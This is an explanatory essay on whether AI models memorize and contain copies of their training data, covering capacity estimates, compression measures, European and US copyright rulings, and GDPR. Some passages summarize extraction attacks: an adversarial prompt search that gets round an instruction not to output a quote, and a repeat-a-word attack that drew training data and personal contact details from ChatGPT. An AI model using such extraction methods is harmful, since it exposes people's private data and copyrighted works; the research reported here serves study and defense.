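Chiang's essay has another example of compression, which fits the claim about summaries better than the JPEG does. The most compact way to store a file of a million worked sums may be to write a calculator program, which can reproduce every sum in the file and also solve sums that were never in it. The program summarizes the file without storing a blurry copy of any sum. Chiang doubted that language models had got this far, because GPT-3 (2020) got only about one in ten five-digit sums right. But his example shows that a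 compact summary may consist of rules, remembered text or both, and that we can't tell which from its size alone.

He also wrote that the comparison with lossy compression would no longer hold if models began to produce text as good as their input. Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it worse, so he predicted that OpenAI would keep chatbot output out of the training data for GPT-4. Some developers now deliberately train on model-generated text, including the BabyLM entrants who used a large model's summaries and translations.

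### A hundred terabytes in a few gigabytes

The most widely quoted statement about compression in the lawsuits came from Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the defendant Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. He said that year that the company had taken a hundred terabytes of data, two billion images, and "squished it down to a 2–4 gigabyte file". In a podcast interview published as Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque Stable Diffusion Stability AI and What's Next*, he spoke of a two-gigabyte file and a "compression of knowledge". *AI as a Compression Problem*, by the blogger dkg, repeats a version from The Atlantic in which he said that the file "can re-create any of those" images.

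The artists who sued Stability AI cited remarks about compression by its former CEO, Emad Mostaque, in their complaint. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did comments by former Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque and Midjourney CEO* (2024) reports that Judge William Orrick found that such remarks made the artists' theory of "compressed copies" plausible, and that he let copyright claims go ahead. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations could support a claim if they were true. Lemley, who has represented defendants in the case, and Cooper think Mostaque almost surely meant compression in the information theorist's sense.

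The strongest version of the remark, that the model could re-create every image in its training data, cannot be true because the file is too small. A file of 2 to 4 gigabytes has only one or two bytes for each of the two billion images, while the originals averaged 50,000 bytes. Just numbering the images would take about four bytes each.

The one or two bytes per picture is an average, so a model could keep much more of some pictures than of others, although defenders of AI companies sometimes go further and treat it as the amount kept of each one. A 2-gigabyte file could hold 40,000 of the original images at full size and nothing else. Those images would make up 0.002% of the training data, and the average over all the images would still be one byte. An artist therefore can't tell from the average whether a particular picture is among them.

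### How much a model can hold

The same argument for language models requires an estimate of how much information a weight can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, and general knowledge doesn't help predict it. If a trained model can encode these sequences in fewer than 11 bits per token, the reduction must come from memorization.

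The researchers added up the bits saved across the dataset and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The models memorized small datasets completely. As the data grew, the total bits saved rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. By that measure, a model with a million weights can hold about 5,100 of the random sequences, however many it trains on. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

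Other experiments give lower numbers than 3.6 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate of around 2 for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 for models that had to memorize random labels. Lemley and Cooper warn that the 3.6 figure comes from small models trained under unusual conditions and is easy to mistake for a fact about all language models. It can still illustrate how the capacity argument works.

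Suppose that it applied to a model with 70 billion weights, and that the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the number that Morris and colleagues give for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Total capacity | 252 billion bits, or 31.5 GB |
| Capacity per token of training data | 0.017 bits |
| Code length of ordinary text | about 3 bits per token |
| Code length of a book of 100,000 tokens | 300,000 bits |
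| Share of the capacity that one such book needs | about one part in 840,000 |

Storing the training text word for word would take nearly 180 times the model's capacity. Even if the model used all its capacity for exact wording, it could store less than 0.6% of the text. So the claim that the model contains all of its training data word for word is false on any of these estimates.

A single book, however, needs only about a millionth of the capacity, so the average does not rule out that the model has memorized one, or even a great many. At 100,000 tokens each, the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 would take up less than a quarter of the 252 billion bits. Even at 0.78 bits per weight, the model would have room for about 180,000 books. These are upper limits, because a real model needs much of its capacity for other things, including the knowledge of English that brings the code length down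 to 3 bits per token. Capacity alone would have allowed Llama 3.1 70B to memorize most of Books3, so the evidence that it has not comes from testing passages.

In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, an October 2026 post, Sag writes that memorization is clearly very small as a share of the training data but may not be small in absolute terms. His example is 0.001% of trillions of tokens. For 15 trillion tokens, that would be 150 million tokens, or the length of 1,500 novels.

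### When the data outgrow the model

Random tokens contain no patterns, whereas real text does, and a model can predict much of it without having memorized it. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. They count as memorized only the bits that the trained model saves beyond what the reference model already saves:

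memorized bits = code length under the reference model − the shorter of the two code lengths

With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Passage | Reference model | Trained model | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive sentence in the training data | 150 bits | 10 bits | 140 bits |
| Common legal notice | 12 bits | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| Sentence the model predicts poorly | 150 bits | 160 bits | 0 bits |

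When trained on real text, the models memorized individual sequences until they reached their capacity. With more data than that, they memorized less of each sequence and became better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces general patterns.

With enough data, the models reproduced training sequences no more often than new ones, so generalization could account for every sequence they reproduced. Because the researchers had removed all duplicates from their data, this result applies to text that appears once in a very large dataset, not to a famous novel that appears many times. It therefore doesn't conflict with the extraction of whole books.

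The choice of reference model creates another difficulty for such books. In these experiments, the reference model had been trained on the same text and much more. If both models had memorized *Harry Potter*, both code lengths would be short, and the formula would give a value near zero for memorization. To use the method, an author would need a reference model that was not trained on the book.

### Prompts as compressed text

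Another test avoids code length and asks how short a prompt can be. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define a ratio for any text that a model can produce:

adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly

The researchers count a text from the training data as memorized if the ratio is greater than 1, meaning that a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it. They reason that such a prompt is too short to contain the whole text, so the model's weights must supply the rest. They preferred this ratio to code length partly because they thought judges would find it easier to understand. They also wanted a measure that does not rise with general skill at prediction, which shortens the code for almost any English text.

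Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a program searches for a short one. It starts with five random tokens and adjusts them to make the desired output more likely. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, it adds five. The prompts it finds are often gibberish. The researchers got the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model to produce a well-known line that begins "Imperfection is beauty" by asking for a famous quote and adding two tokens, "Iron imper". When they instructed the model not to give famous quotes, it refused an ordinary request. A different suffix of similar length still produced the line, so the instruction had changed the model's behavior without removing anything from its weights.

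They then tested an open model, Pythia 1.4B, on four kinds of text. It had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations and some sentences from Wikipedia, mainly formulaic ones that appear on many websites. It had a ratio of 1 or less for every sentence from news articles published after its training and every string of random tokens. Larger Pythia models had memorized more of the quotations.

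This argument depends mostly on the controls, because token counts are a crude measure of information. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits, five times as much as a typical token of English prose needs. A gibberish prompt of 10 tokens could therefore, in principle, encode 50 tokens of a text absent from the model's training data. The search found no prompts that came close to this for the news articles, although a similar search did find one that made Llama 2 13B produce the basketball player's remark from 2026.

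Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge another exception. A chat model can answer a short request to count from 1 to 1,000 with thousands of tokens, so the ratio is enormous, but the model may be following a rule, as Chiang's calculator would. They set such cases aside because they were mainly interested in creative works, for which no short rule exists.

### Sag's objection and the reply

In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Sag accepts that "compression" is accurate as computer scientists use the word, but he calls it "thoroughly misleading" for everyone else. Most people know compression from MP3s, JPEGs and zip files, which they treat as equivalent to the originals. These formats also work predictably. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of sound from every song, by criteria that engineers chose in advance, but a language model memorizes unevenly, and nobody can reliably predict which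 works it will memorize. Sag adds that "abstraction" and "learning" would be equally valid names for what training does, and that none of these words specifies how much detail a model keeps.

The argument in *Bartz* illustrates the confusion. It compares training to making a zip file in which some of the contents are lost, but zip compression is lossless. Listeners could conclude that a model restores every word of its training data, as a zip file does, or that it doesn't, if they remember only the remark about lost contents. The analogy doesn't settle whether a given model can reproduce a given author's book.

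Lemley and Cooper agree that training is not like making a zip file or an MP3, and that the comparison may mislead a court. But they reply that Sag has refuted only this everyday analogy, and that training is still compression in the information theorist's sense. For memorized works, they argue, the weights preserve specific text with high fidelity. In their view, Sag treats memorization as legally relevant but dismisses the technical account that explains it. They also think it is an exaggeration to call a language model "a lossless archive of its training data" because it can losslessly compress the kind of text it predicts well.

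Despite their different language, both sides hold that a model memorizes some works and not others, so recovering one novel from a model doesn't show that it stores everything in its training data. Sag is right that the label "compression" doesn't prove that a model memorized a particular book, but Lemley and Cooper are right that a measurement can. A code length of only a few bits for a long, distinctive passage, checked against text the model never trained on, would be evidence of memorization whether or not anyone called it compression.

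They still differ on which legal question the measurement helps to answer. Sag is concerned with fair use, which he would judge by a model's ordinary output. Lemley and Cooper ask whether the model itself counts as a copy of a work. If it does, making or downloading the model could infringe copyright even if the model never produced a sentence of the work, although fair use might still excuse it.

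## Whether a model contains copies of works or personal data

In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether a trained model is itself a copy of works in its training data. On November 4, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not. On November 11, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's language models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. No US court had decided the question when Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026.

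If the weights do contain a copy, a filter on the output is no defense to a claim over making or downloading them.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, the society that licenses music for German songwriters, had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of well-known songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) gives one example, a plain request for the chorus of "Atemlos", a hit by Kristina Bach. Some answers were exact and others slightly altered. The law firm Freshfields describes output with a few correct lines followed by invented ones. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics.

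GEMA compared a model to a database that always gives the same output for the same prompt, which is wrong for any chatbot that samples its tokens. OpenAI replied that its models store no particular texts and only reflect, in their parameters, what they learned from the whole training set. That description is accurate but doesn't answer GEMA's complaint, because a model can learn from the whole training set and still give one song's words a probability close to 1.

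The court declined to choose between them. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, quotes the judges as saying that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail". It was enough for them that the models contained the lyrics in a form from which someone could reproduce them. They inferred this because the lyrics were in the training data, simple prompts made the models output them, and they were too long and complex to match by chance. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and a copy that people can perceive only with a device still counts. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the judges therefore thought it irrelevant that the lyrics exist only as probability values spread over many parameters.

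Memorization researchers reason much as the court did. A prompt that names a song doesn't supply its lyrics, so a few correct lines in the output are evidence that the model memorized them. But they are evidence for only those lines, and the court described the full lyrics as having gone into the parameters. This difference may not have affected the result, since the reproduction right also covers parts of a work.

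OpenAI also relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis to find patterns and trends. The court accepted that the exception covers preparing a training corpus, such as converting web pages into machine-readable text. It did not extend the exception to memorization, because incorporating the lyrics themselves into a model goes beyond analyzing them. The judges also held that songwriters could not have silently consented to memorization, because OpenAI itself had described it as a rare, abnormal error.

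The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and in their output, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also awarded damages. For prompts as simple as GEMA's, the judges rejected OpenAI's argument that users are responsible for what they prompt a chatbot to write. The ruling is under appeal.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI for using its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. That left a claim under a rule against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". Getty argued that Stability AI had copied the photographs to make the model and that this was enough to make the model an infringing copy, without claiming that the weights stored them.

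Judge Joanna Smith adopted the experts' account that such models learn the statistics of patterns in images rather than storing the images. The experts pointed out that the training collection took up about 220 terabytes and the weights only 3.44 gigabytes, so the weights could not hold all of it. As with Mostaque's remark about compression, the ratio rules out a copy of every picture but not a copy of a particular one. Smith also found no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of the works in the case, though she accepted that such models can memorize, for instance, watermarks that appear on a great many training images.

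Her legal test came partly from an earlier case about a memory chip, which had been an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. She reasoned that an article that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy. She agreed with Getty that intangible storage, such as storage in the cloud, can count as an article. But the claim failed because, on the evidence before her, the weights had never stored any of Getty's works. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to take this point to the Court of Appeal.

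| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty Images v. Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's argument | The weights contain the lyrics | Making the weights involved copying the photographs |
| Evidence of memorization | Simple prompts returned lyrics | None for any work in the case |
| The court's picture of the model | Parameters can hold a work as scattered probability values | Parameters hold learned statistics, not images |
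| Legal test | Can people perceive the work again with technical help? | Does the article contain a copy, or did it ever? |
| Result | The models contain copies | The model is not a copy |

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Neither court held that training always puts a copy in the weights or that it never can. Taylor Wessing considers the courts' approaches comparable and attributes the different outcomes to the evidence. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* also warns against treating the decisions as opposites.

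Smith and the Munich judges differ on what follows from saying that a model "learns patterns". Smith took this description as a reason to deny that the model stores images, whereas the Munich judges thought the choice between "learning" and "storing" made no difference once the model had output the lyrics. An English court would have to address the issue if a photographer brought it a near-exact copy of her picture that the model had produced.

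Such copies exist. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of 350,000 images that were heavily duplicated in Stable Diffusion's training data. They found near-copies of about a hundred of the originals. That is a tiny share of images chosen because they were likely to be memorized, but the owner of a copied image would have the evidence that Getty lacked.

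### From lyrics to melodies

On July 31, 2026, the same chamber of the Munich court applied its reasoning to music in a case between GEMA and Suno, a US company whose model turns short prompts into songs. GEMA claimed that the model had memorized six compositions, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Conventus Law, GEMA's prompts contained only the lyrics, a style and the title, with nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times to obtain a match.

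Suno argued that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA had claimed only six works. That is the right reply, because a limit on average capacity does not rule out copies of particular works. The court also compared the weights to a JPEG file, which scatters its information, and to an MP3, which keeps only what people can hear. These comparisons support the court's narrow point that scattered and incomplete storage can still be a copy, but neither is a good guide to how a model retains text or music.

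The evidence was weaker than in the case about lyrics. The court held that one matching output per work was enough and refused to appoint an expert, partly because Suno had offered no other explanation for the matches. Lyrics constrain where the stressed beats fall, though they don't determine the melody, and a person who tries 176 times can pick the closest result. GEMA or Suno could have run the same number of prompts with lyrics from songs released after the model was trained, to see how often the output resembles the real tune by chance. A long melody would probably almost never match by chance, but the court didn't require either side to show this.

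The court did reject one of GEMA's claims because of the number of attempts. European law separately protects the right to make a work available so that people can get it when they choose, and a user who may need 176 tries cannot do that. The court still found that Suno had infringed a broader right by offering the model to the public, and it did not require the model to reproduce a work reliably for the weights to count as a copy.

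The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology, the exception for text and data mining does not cover training on protected works at all. Suno can still appeal, but if other courts agreed, a few memorized songs could make training on a whole collection unlawful.

### Like Company v. Google

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the meaning of EU copyright law for all member states. The Munich judges saw no need to refer GEMA's case against OpenAI to that court. They mentioned that a Hungarian case already before it, *Like Company v. Google*, would clarify the issues, though that now looks less likely.

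Like Company runs news and entertainment websites in Hungary. It alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on articles from these sites, and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced articles in its answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court referred four questions in April 2025, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, called the reference "factually murky" because it confuses a chatbot, a language model and a search engine.

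An advocate general advises the Court of Justice of the European Union before it rules, and the judges can disagree. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Szpunar recommended that the Court refuse to answer the two questions about training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Training also falls outside the publisher's right, which covers only "online use" of a press publication, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He discussed training anyway, including the status of the finished model. He concluded that training involves acts of reproduction, but cautioned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional.

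Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) called the opinion a setback for Google, but the setback concerns the chatbot system rather than the model's weights. Szpunar considers that Gemini's chatbot may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances by searching the web and putting the articles it finds into the model's input.

Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation after the opinion. If the judges follow Szpunar, they will leave the status of memorized works to a later case.

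The copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz accepts the Munich ruling but resists a wider one. In *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, on his blog TechnoLlama, he disputes some of the court's language but agrees that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics. In *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, posted after the Luxembourg hearing in March 2026, he objects to treating the patterns in weights as copies. The two positions are consistent because a memorized lyric is a particular text, unlike most of what a model learns.

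### Are the files in the computer?

American scholars have debated the question without a ruling on it. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorized a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. They conclude that such a model is a copy of that data under copyright law. Memorization happens during training, so a user who extracts a passage reveals a copy that already exists. For the same reason, Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison with a video recorder, which copies any program equally well, whereas a model reproduces some works far more readily than others.

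The US Copyright Office took a similar view in its May 2025 report on training. It saw a strong argument that copying the weights infringes when a model has memorized protected expression, but not when it hasn't. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cited no case in support.

Aline Larroyed attacks the comparison with files in *The Fallacy of the File* (2025). As Lemley and Cooper summarize her argument, memorization is a metaphor and does not work like file storage, so it should not matter to copyright. They reply that she takes a joke in a title literally and overlooks the technical meaning of "memorization". Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the Munich ruling, makes the related objection that developers make ordinary copies when they collect and clean texts, but the finished model is a huge matrix of numbers that nobody can open to read a song.

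Whether a model contains a copy of a work depends on whether someone can get the work back out, not on whether the weights are readable. An MP3 contains a song even though nobody can read the song by looking at the file's bytes. The critics are right that, for most works in the training data, no one has shown that the work can be recovered from the model.

### Lemley and Cooper's functional test

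Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will rule that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. This narrow test would help Lemley's former clients in the AI industry, but the article also concludes that some models contain copies.

The statute's wording is little help. It defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed, and defines "fixed" as embodied in a copy "by or under the authority of the author". Under a literal reading, a pirated DVD would not be a copy. Courts have ignored this problem, and Lemley and Cooper expect them to decide whether weights are copies by reasoning from the law's purpose and from older technologies.

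Microsoft Word contains every letter needed to write *Harry Potter*, but no one says that the novel is in Word, because a user has to type in the whole book to get it out. By contrast, a user can retrieve a file from a disk with just its name. In the video game *No Man's Sky*, an algorithm generates each planet when the player arrives, and a court would probably say that a planet no one has visited is not yet fixed in the game. In these examples, whether a system contains a work depends on how much of the work the user has to supply and on whether the rest already exists in a definite form.

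Whether a model contains a copy is easy to answer for some works. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel in Llama 3.1 70B, or at least a near-perfect blueprint for one, because the model can reproduce almost all of the book every time. They see no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, since thousands of attempts with current methods recover nothing significant.

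It is hard to say whether a model contains a work that it produces only some of the time, such as a passage that comes out once in 1,000 tries. Lemley and Cooper picture the model as an enormous decision tree that branches at every token, with the passage at the end of one path. They ask why, if that path counts as a copy of a work, all the other paths wouldn't count as works too, including those that match nothing anyone has written.

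One reply is that the paths are not equally probable, since training on the passage has made it far more probable than ordinary prose of the same length. This shows that the weights hold information about the passage, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the model may give an even higher probability to a continuation that no one ever wrote, and few people would call that a stored work.

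The number of tries also depends on the decoding rule, which is not part of the weights. Lemley and Cooper report that deterministic methods can often recover a passage nearly word for word with a single prompt, even when random sampling would produce it only once in 1,000 tries. Someone who downloads an open model can choose the decoding rule, while a chatbot's users generally cannot. A court that asks whether extraction is "straightforward" therefore has to decide who is doing the extracting and with what tools.

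Lemley and Cooper expect future methods to extract more than today's. If a model contains a copy only when current methods can extract it, a court could find no copy this year and find one later in the same weights. A company that runs a downloaded model would then have trouble knowing in advance whether it was infringing. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition avoids this dependence on current methods because it requires only that reconstruction be possible. But that is a very broad standard for passages like those in *The Da Vinci Code* that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear.

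Lemley and Cooper call their own prediction unsatisfying as policy. US law could still excuse a copy in the weights as fair use. The judges in Munich had no similar general defense to apply. They considered a statutory exception and found that it did not cover memorization.

### Copies and influence in image models

The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* have argued since 2023 that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their pictures. In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint and told them to clarify whether they meant that the model holds the images themselves or mathematical instructions for reconstructing them. He allowed an amended complaint to go forward in August 2024. At that early stage, he did not consider it an obstacle that the works might exist in the model only as mathematical representations. That view is compatible with the later Munich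 judgment.

They also claimed more broadly that a model is automatically a "derivative work" of everything in its training data, as a translation is of a novel. Orrick rejected this claim in 2023, and the judge in *Kadrey* called a similar claim against Meta "nonsensical". US courts generally require a derivative work to be substantially similar to the original, and a list of weights does not resemble a novel. An author suing over the weights therefore has to show that they contain her work.

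Many artists worry less about stored copies than about generated pictures that seem to draw on their work. Tracing an output to a training image is a different problem from extracting that image. The direct method is to retrain the model without the image and see whether the output changes, but this takes far too much computation to repeat for millions of pictures. Zheng Dai and David Gifford proposed a shortcut in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). They built an image generator from several components, each trained on a different but overlapping part of the data. To remove the influence of one image, they switched off every component trained on it. They returned to the question in *Nature Communications* in August 2026.

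As the training set grew, fewer outputs depended on any single image. For some outputs, removing any one training image made no real difference. An artist who suspects that one of these outputs came from her picture could not prove it by this method, and a scheme that paid artists for each output would have no particular artist to pay for these.

The result does not show that the model lacks copies. If a famous photograph appears a thousand times in the training data, removing one file changes very little, even though repetition makes memorization more likely. The method would have to remove all thousand copies together to detect the photograph's influence.

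### Personal data in the weights

Copyright protects expression, so copyright questions usually depend on exact or nearly exact wording, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information relating to an identifiable person, in any wording. If someone can learn from a model where a private individual lives, it does not matter whether the model repeats the words of its source. Tests that look for exact sequences can therefore miss personal data that a model would paraphrase.

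In a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data. If so, storing a model does not by itself count as processing personal data under the GDPR, and people cannot demand that a developer correct or delete their data in the weights. They can still make such demands about a chatbot's input and output. The authority also concluded that training a model unlawfully would not by itself make using the model unlawful.

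The first premise of the argument that models contain no personal data is that training breaks text into tokens and the weights record relations among these fragments, none of which identifies anyone. This describes the parts correctly, but the whole can still contain information about a person, just as an address book does even though no single byte of it identifies anyone. The relevant test is whether the model outputs the fragments in the right order, and it does so for memorized text.

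The authority also argued that a chatbot may produce a true statement about a person by coincidence. Coincidence can explain a statement that pairs a common name with a likely occupation, but it is not a plausible explanation for a person's correct ten-digit phone number that was not in the prompt. The odds of guessing such a number are about one in ten billion. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, including some that appeared in only one training document.

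The remaining premise, that extraction takes disproportionate effort, is more plausible. The GDPR treats a person as identifiable only if someone is reasonably likely to use the means that would identify them. But in 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training data, including a real person's contact details, by telling it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. They collected more than 10,000 memorized passages for about $200. However, they could not choose whose details came out. Finding a particular private citizen's address may be much harder, and for many people it may be impossible because the model never memorized it.

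The evidence therefore shows that some language models store personal data, but not that every model trained on personal data contains all of it, or even any that a person could recover.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took an intermediate position in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must examine each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting training data about individuals directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must both be insignificant. Both assessments take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board expects developers to document how well a model resists known attacks.

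This approach fits the research better than Hamburg's because the answer depends on measurements of a particular model. It is also demanding, since a developer can show that known attacks fail but not that a better one won't succeed next year. Lemley and Cooper's copyright test has the same problem. If regulators find that a model contains personal data, the developer may have to erase some of it, and removing data from weights is much harder than deleting a row from a database.

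Later court decisions have addressed related questions. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The case concerned Meta's use of the posts, not what the finished model would contain. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which an EU agency had given the consultancy Deloitte comments by shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data may be personal for an organization that can link it to individuals but not for one that can't. If this reasoning were applied to weights, the same model could contain personal data for a laboratory that still has the training data and the skill to extract it, but not for a small company that only runs the model.

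## Whether a model looks answers up or works them out

A model that has memorized a song can output its lyrics without working anything out. Some critics think language models produce all their output this way. They call the model a lookup table, a list that pairs inputs with stored answers, and conclude that it will fail on any question whose answer was not in its training data. A lookup table contains only its entries. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

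Taken strictly, the comparison is false for every large language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token inputs is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

A complete table would need a row for every possible input, which is more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Even for inputs of three tokens, the table would have 125 trillion rows, so a model with a trillion weights would have only one weight for every 125 rows. People who compare models with tables must therefore mean something weaker, for example that a model stores pieces of its training text and returns whichever pieces best match the input.

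### What behavior can show

Conversation alone cannot rule out even the strict version in principle. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that exchanges typed messages with a judge for an hour. Its programmers have stored every conversation that fits in an hour of typing and in which one side's messages are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

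Block's machine would converse as well as a person, but he concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters by relaying each one's moves to the other. The games may be brilliant, but they don't show that the man is good at chess. So whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on how the system produced it.

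Block rejected the objection that any machine people design shows only its designers' intelligence. He argued that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own. Language models fall somewhere between that machine and one that looks up replies people typed in, because nobody typed in their replies but people did write most of the text they were trained on.

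Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a similar point with the example of a driver called Maha, who knows one route home by heart. Her partner phones and asks her to collect the children from school on the way, and she arrives home with them. Her arrival doesn't show how she found the school. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, tried every road until she reached it, or had a habit of turning right that happened to take her there.

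Block's machine would need an impossible amount of storage in practice, but he is arguing about what is possible in principle. A real model has a limited number of weights, so its behavior is better evidence of whether it looks answers up. There are 10²⁰ ways to pick two numbers of up to ten digits. If a model with a trillion weights reliably adds pairs chosen at random, without a calculator, it cannot have stored all the sums. To learn what it does instead, researchers have to look inside the model.

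### The stochastic parrot

The best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of ever-larger language models. The paper describes such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", based on how often the forms occur together but without reference to meaning.

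Their argument starts from the view that language pairs forms with meanings. A model's training data contains only the forms, so in their view the model has no access to the meanings. People who talk to each other also share some common ground and intend to convey something, whereas a model has no such intention. Readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to text that somebody wrote for a reason. The danger is that they will trust fluent text when nobody is accountable for its truth. In one of the paper's examples, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

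None of this requires the model to copy its output. The paper discusses extracting personal data as a separate risk because it does not depend on readers mistaking the text for meaningful communication. In a 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Emily Bender calls the phrase one of several attempts to make vivid what language models do when people use them to generate text.

Many people nevertheless use "parrot" to mean that a model only repeats. Yetman separates two readings of the original sentence. The first is that models combine tokens according to their statistics in the training text, which describes the task but not the method. The second is that a model draws at random on a stored table of combinations. Only the second predicts failure on new problems, and Yetman describes two experiments that test it.

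Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "A4, E6, B3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. At its best, 99.99% of the moves it produced were legal. They then trained it again with a quarter of the game tree missing. On ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, even though a table of the training games would have had no entry for many of the positions.

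Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model 60 examples pairing numerical color codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colors from another part. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they randomly shuffled the codes and names in the examples. They then changed all the codes by the same rule, so that every color had the wrong code but kept its position relative to the others. The model still scored 36%, although memorized codes would have been useless. Its accuracy was low, partly because "wine" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red", but the model was evidently using the relations between colors.

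Some critics reply that a model resembles a fuzzy table, which can match a new input to similar ones. Suppose a translation program pairs "cat" with "chat" and "kitten" with "chaton". Given the unfamiliar word "kitty", it might output "chaton" because "kitty" shares more pairs of letters with "kitten" than with "cat". Yetman responds that a program that groups words by their shared features is already representing those features. Whatever one calls such a program, it can handle new inputs, so the comparison no longer supports the conclusion that a model can't.

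The experiments count against the 2021 paper's statement that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". They do not affect the argument about communicative intent, since a network can track an Othello board without intending to communicate anything.

### How a model recalls a fact

The comparison with a table works best for arbitrary facts. Nobody can deduce from the name "Space Needle" that the tower is in Seattle. A model that correctly completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" without a search tool must have stored something that connects the tower and the city.

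Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token of the input as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. A layer's attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately, using thousands of artificial neurons.

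A neuron in the feed-forward part has one set of weights that determines what it responds to, called its key, and another that determines what it adds, called its value. In simplified form:

activation = f(key · input vector)

output of the layer = activation₁ × value₁ + activation₂ × value₂ + …

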